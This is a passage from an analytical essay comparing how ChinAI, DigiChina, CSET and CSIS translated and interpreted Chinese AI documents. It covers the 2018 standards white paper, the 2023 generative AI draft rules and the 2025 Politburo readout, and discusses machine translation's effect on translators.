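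Ding has worried about this problem too. When ChinAI passed 10,000 subscribers, he wrote that newsletters "dominated by a singular (often male) voice" can do harm if they grow too big, since the aim is a more diverse set of perspectives on Chinese AI. His remedies are partial. Contributors help him, as Zixian Ma did with the technical passages about the wolf, but Ding had already picked that article. Readers also vote on a shortlist that Ding draws up.

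Ding's preference for what he calls "slow news" does more good. He favours subjects that will not attract a mass audience, and he returns to old ones. In March 2026 he updated an issue from May 2018 on a possible Chinese counterpart to the American data company Palantir. In *Abandoned?*, he checked whether three Chinese organisations had kept up the AI safety benchmarks they had launched with some fanfare. Only CAICT seemed to publish regular updates, but he thought it had narrowed its tests to hallucinations, the false statements that models invent. He repeated this claim in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, then withdrew it about two months later because he had missed the tests on code.

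Ding found the mistake because he returned to the subject, but he had overlooked a set of tests on a benchmark he was following closely, and he admitted that he had so far read only half of the 40-page report that corrected him. Readers can check ChinAI against other newsletters. *AI Safety in China #26*, for example, describes CAICT's February 2026 overhaul of the benchmark, the most comprehensive so far, which added risks from the most advanced models.

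### Machine translation

In *Is translation already dead in the AI era?* (March 2024), Ding addressed AI's threat to his own craft by translating Anne's op-ed from the Chinese edition of the *Financial Times*. Anne, who had worked from English into Chinese, found that ChatGPT translated no better than Google Translate, but she valued being able to consult it at any hour, as she would a colleague. Her best example of its limits was the phrase "limited evidence" in an academic abstract on whether bilingual children are slower to learn to speak. Researchers use the phrase to mean that the evidence is too weak to support the conclusion, but both programs produced Chinese that meant there was some evidence for the delay.

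She compared AI translation to McDonald's, which is cheap and convenient but has not put other restaurants out of business. The best human translators would be like Michelin-starred chefs serving demanding clients, while newcomers and translators of average skill would have to reach that level or combine translation with something else. Ding preferred to think of ChinAI as soup noodles from a hole-in-the-wall shop that the locals swear by, and asked readers to keep reminding him not to get too big. In the same issue, he mentioned a lull in paid subscriptions but did not blame AI for it.

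Anne's forecast for ordinary translators has held up better than her account of the machines' weaknesses. Many agencies have stopped paying people to translate subtitles from scratch and now have them correct machine output, according to FT Chinese's *How AI has de-skilled translation*. In September 2026, Sixth Tone's *Did AI Find Murakami's Voice?* described a literature undergraduate whose AI tool produced a near-perfect Mandarin version of Haruki Murakami's new novel in four hours for two dollars. If software can translate a literary novel, it can probably translate a WeChat article about cloud computing.

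Ding does not seem to have returned to the question at any length, though he was still publishing translations in the same format that August. Others have automated more of the work. In *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, Peng (2026) explained that an AI agent compiles and drafts most of his weekly digest of Chinese AI news, which he then checks and edits. His feed took in 132 stories, 68 of them in Chinese, during a quiet holiday week in October.

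Software can therefore do much of the finding as well as the translating. Ding still remembers eight years of Chinese debates and knows which outlets deserve trust, though how long that knowledge will stay scarce is harder to predict. Machine translation also weakens the complaint about his taste, because each preview in "Around the Horn" links to the Chinese original. A reader whose favourite loses the vote can get a machine translation within minutes.

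## The same documents in different hands, and who used the translations

Jeffrey Ding has translated for DigiChina as well as for his own newsletter. In 2018 he worked on part of a Chinese white paper about AI standards, and CSET later published a full English translation. Both trackers also covered draft rules for generative AI in 2023 and a Politburo meeting in 2025. These cases give some idea of what readers miss when they rely on one tracker.

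### The 2018 white paper on AI standards

A technical standard is an agreed specification, for example of how to test a facial recognition system. *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (Ding, Triolo and Sacks, 2018) explained that Chinese domestic standards also work rather like regulation, because auditors can check companies against them even when they are not formally binding. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a think tank under the industry ministry, compiled the white paper with some thirty companies, universities and research institutes.

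DigiChina's *Excerpts from China’s ‘White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Standardization’* (2018) is Ding's translation of section 3.3, on safety, ethics and privacy, and section 3.4, on why standards matter. Paul Triolo edited it. The two sections take up about four pages of a main text of more than fifty, going by the contents list in CSET's version.

They were a good choice for anyone who wanted to know whether Chinese experts worried about AI. The drafters warned that an AI system, once started, makes decisions without further instructions, and that its designers may not foresee the results. They observed that nuclear technology requires expensive infrastructure, whereas people with the right skills can build AI anywhere, and its spread is hard to track. They concluded that a system's goals had to be consistent with the interests and morals of most humans, which Western researchers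 would recognise as the alignment problem.

The passage on privacy is unexpectedly frank. The drafters thought that user consent was no longer enough, because AI can infer private facts from public data, and facts about someone's friends from that person's behaviour online. They also wanted more attention to the harm that government departments and officials could do by misusing personal data. The Chinese privacy debate that Ding described to McKinsey, by contrast, was about companies.

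Readers can also use the excerpt to check the commentary on it. Ding and colleagues counted four ethical principles: human interests, liability, transparency, and "consistency of rights and responsibilities", under which companies accept some supervision but may keep their trade secrets. MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* lists three and leaves out transparency. In Ding's translation, the drafters number only two, human interests and liability, and place the others, including transparency, under liability. They wanted people to know why an AI system had made a decision mainly so that someone could be held responsible, and did not present transparency as a right of the person affected.

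Most of the remaining fifty pages are about standards. The full text surveys AI technologies and the industry, describes the Chinese and international committees that write standards, and proposes a system with six categories. Security and ethics form the last category and get less than a page. Someone who read only the excerpt could easily think ethics was the white paper's main subject.

The preface is also much more competitive in tone. It says that China and the rest of the world were "basically on the same starting line" in AI standards, and that China had to move quickly or lose the opportunity. It repeats the hope in the AIDP that AI would help the authorities follow changes in collective psychology.

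One sentence in the preface closely resembles one in section 3.4, which allows a rough comparison of the translators. CSET's version calls standardisation "the commanding heights of industry competition", and Ding's calls it "a key point in industrial competition". If the Chinese is the same in both, as seems likely, Ding replaced a military metaphor with a rather flat phrase.

Ding and colleagues also gave DigiChina's readers a summary of much of the white paper beyond those four pages. They reported that it listed 23 standards as urgent and some 200 as published, in progress or proposed. They also reported that a Chinese delegation had presented it in Beijing in April 2018, at the first meeting of a new international committee on AI standards. The American National Standards Institute won a contested election to run the secretariat, and a senior director at Huawei became the committee's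 chair.

Ding and colleagues worried that Chinese influence would favour technical bodies close to government over independent civil society groups, none of which had helped to write the white paper. However, their list of its contributors includes the Chinese arms of IBM, Intel and Panasonic.

DigiChina and CSET both made the white paper sound more official than it was. DigiChina attributed it to the Standardization Administration of China, and CSET called it "government-issued", though a careful reader could learn more from CSET's notes, which list CESI as the "compiling unit" and the state agency only as the "guidance unit". According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, people regarded the paper as the work of a professional institute and could use it only as a general reference. Five central regulators later issued guidelines with more authority.

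After the white paper, Ding contributed to DigiChina again in November 2018, when he and Cameron Hickert published an article on what senior Chinese officials were hearing about AI competition and policy.

### The 2023 draft rules on generative AI

The CAC's draft rules of April 2023 suited DigiChina's approach well because companies needed to know the exact wording. DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) gives all 21 articles in English with the Chinese text below. The four translators included Rogier Creemers and CSET's Helen Toner. DigiChina also consulted a rival translation by China Law Translate during editing.

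The draft made a company offering a chatbot responsible for everything the chatbot produced, even when customers reached the model through another company's app. Output had to reflect "Socialist Core Values" and be "true and accurate". Companies also had to ensure that their training data was accurate and diverse. If a model produced forbidden content, they had three months to train it not to do so again. Fines ran from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, very little for a company like Baidu, but regulators could also suspend the service.

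In DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future*, specialists explained what the wording might mean in practice. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that rules on AI-generated media, in force only since January, already covered almost the same uses. The CAC had written those rules with deepfakes in mind and now had to deal with chatbots. Triolo noted that censors could no longer rely on lists of forbidden keywords. Creemers expected Chinese companies to put their models into cars and household goods, since people rarely ask such products about politics.

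Toner found an apparent contradiction between Article 2, which applied the rules to research and development, and the later articles, which dealt only with companies providing products and services. She also thought the training data requirements would probably make it hard for Chinese developers to keep pace with foreign ones. DeepSeek's releases at the end of 2024 suggest she overestimated this obstacle, although she was judging a draft.

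A draft cannot show how affected companies will respond. Sun and Zeng noted in *Unveiling China’s Generative AI Regulation* that industry participants and legal experts made public statements during the comment period, which gave some idea of what they were telling the regulator. Ding looks for this kind of Chinese material.

ChinAI covered a company's view of the subject the following February, in *Tencent Research Institute releases Large Model Security & Ethics Report* (2024). Ding later recalled, in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*, that Tencent's researchers had highlighted an international list of ten critical vulnerabilities in large language models. The February issue appeared ten months after the draft and reported separate news. Someone who knew only Tencent's concerns could miss that political content came first on the CAC's list of what models should not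 say. The draft, in turn, would teach a reader little about how attackers might exploit the models.

### The Politburo session of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, held its second study session on AI. The first was in 2018. A professor lectured, Xi Jinping spoke, and the state news agency Xinhua published a readout the next day. An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk called it one of very few direct statements by Xi on AI, which helps explain why analysts paid close attention to single words.

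Ben Murphy had finished CSET's translation, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), by 28 April, far faster than CSET's usual pace. DigiChina did not make its own translation. In DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, Graham Webster referred readers to Murphy's, published comments by eight specialists, and noted where their wording differed from Murphy's. CSIS also published a translation, *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, with the Chinese alongside.

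| Chinese term | CSET | CSIS | DigiChina's forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 新型举国体制 | new structure for leveraging national capabilities | new national system | new "whole-of-nation" approach |
| 自主可控 | autonomously controllable | autonomous, controllable | independent/indigenous and controllable |
| 安全 | safety | safety | safe, with a note that "secure" is also possible |
| 国际公共产品 | international public good | international public good | "global public good" in two comments, "international" in one |

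The first term describes how China plans to organise its effort. "Whole-of-nation" suggests a government directing everyone towards one goal. The official English in Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025), "new system for mobilizing the resources nationwide", gives much the same impression. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, explained in the forum that the "new" version combines strong state support with an acceptance that breakthroughs come from the market. CSET's wording allows for this meaning, but people searching for the slogan's usual English name won't find it there. Readers learn almost nothing from CSIS's "new national system".

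The second term, *zizhu kekong*, describes the hardware and software that Xi wanted China to build. "Autonomously controllable" is an unfortunate translation in a text about AI because it suggests machines that control themselves. Webster explains in a note that the term clearly means free from problematic foreign dependence or interference. His two alternatives, "independent" and "indigenous," imply somewhat different policies. An independent system could contain foreign parts as long as no foreign government could cut off the supply, whereas Chinese companies would have to make an indigenous one themselves. DigiChina had translated *zizhu* as "indigenous" in the draft rules of 2023. Triolo read Xi's sentence as a direct response to American technology controls, and either translation supports that reading.

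The third term is *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security" and had caused trouble in the AIDP. In the notes to CSET's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2025), Murphy's team defined safety as protection from accidental harm and security as protection from deliberate harm, and left the choice to the translator. One chart in that document has a category called "Safety and governance", which the next chart calls "Security and governance".

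For the Politburo readout, the choice affects whether Xi seems to have changed his mind. He used the same Chinese phrase in 2018 and 2025, but DigiChina translated it as "secure, reliable, and controllable" in 2018 and Murphy translated it as "safety, reliability, and controllability" in 2025. A note in Murphy's translation directs readers to DigiChina's, and anyone who compares the two could conclude that Xi's concern had shifted from enemies to accidents.

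The readout contained better evidence of a change elsewhere. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, noted that the leadership had for the first time called the risks "unprecedented" and given them a whole paragraph. They also noted that Xi named no particular technology or danger, so it is unclear from the readout which risks he meant.

Webster's notes did not cover the fourth term, which mattered to the argument of one contributor, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment. Singer wrote that Xi had borrowed the phrase "global public good" from international statements on AI safety, and took this as a sign that such ideas were influencing Chinese policy. But the Chinese word rendered as "global" means "international", as both CSET and CSIS translated it. ChinaTalk's contributor blamed Xinhua's English report for the mistake. He or she still thought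 some influence plausible, but pointed out that Xi was describing the benefits of AI, while the earlier statements had described AI *safety* as the public good. Singer's conclusion may be right, but the phrase is weaker evidence for it than he thought.

The forum's reliance on CSET caused another problem. CSET's English omits a sentence, present in the Chinese text at CSIS, that admits to "shortcomings and weaknesses in basic theories and key core technologies". CSET's readers learn that China must "face disparities head-on" but not, at that point, what the disparities are. The omission makes Xi sound more confident than he was, though in the next paragraph he calls for breakthroughs in the same areas.

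CSIS also made mistakes. It has Xi asking for an "industry-led, research-oriented" innovation system, when he called for companies to lead and to work with universities, research institutes and users. CSET translated this correctly, but it took another phrase, a Chinese figure of speech, literally. It has Xi telling officials to do a good job of "writing S&T financing documents", when he was asking them to make good use of finance for technology. None of these errors is serious alone, but a reader with only one English version would have no way of noticing them.

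### Who used the translations

The translators are among the most regular users of each other's work. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* (2021), a translation of the later edition, directs readers to DigiChina's version of the AIDP. The 2025 guidelines direct them to DigiChina's lexicon entry on *qiangguo*, which CSET translates as "powerhouse". CSET evidently thought these good enough that it did not need to redo them. The endorsement is not wholly independent, since Toner worked at CSET and also translated for DigiChina. CSET's notes from 2025 still give the old New America addresses instead of the newer Stanford ones.

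The China Aerospace Studies Institute, the United States Air Force's research institute on China, republished the AIDP translation as *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* and thanked DigiChina for it. It also shared CSET's translation of a Chinese document on AI ethics and praised the team. Military readers therefore had easy access to both translations, but republication doesn't show whether either changed any decision.

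The Australian National University archived DigiChina's translation of the draft generative AI rules within three months of its release. The archive's label for the file, "ChinAI_86", is unrelated to Ding's newsletter but could easily mislead someone counting citations of the newsletter.

A reading list from the Centre for the Governance of AI shows how researchers might use the trackers together. In *Artificial Intelligence and China*, Ding, Fischer and colleagues (2020) put four DigiChina translations in their section on official documents, calling the AIDP a must-read, and listed DigiChina's analyses separately under governance. ChinAI supplied one translated white paper for the official section, but most of the ChinAI entries cover other subjects, such as a leak of surveillance data, the police, AI companies in Xinjiang and the workers who label training data. Because Ding was the first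 author, the list is poor evidence of ChinAI's reputation but better evidence of how he saw the division of labour between the trackers.

Other users relied on the translated texts more than on the translators' opinions. The Hindu took its figure for China's computing power from Ding's translation of a white paper, and did not need to share his view of Chinese AI. MERICS described the principles in the 2018 standards white paper in words very close to Ding's, which suggests that it worked from his translation. Scholars who cite a law from Creemers's older collection may likewise disagree with what he has written about China.

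In June 2019 Ding brought his analysis to Washington more directly, testifying to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission on how Chinese and American AI capabilities compared. The testimony was his own assessment, so anyone who cites it is citing Ding rather than the Chinese writers he translates.
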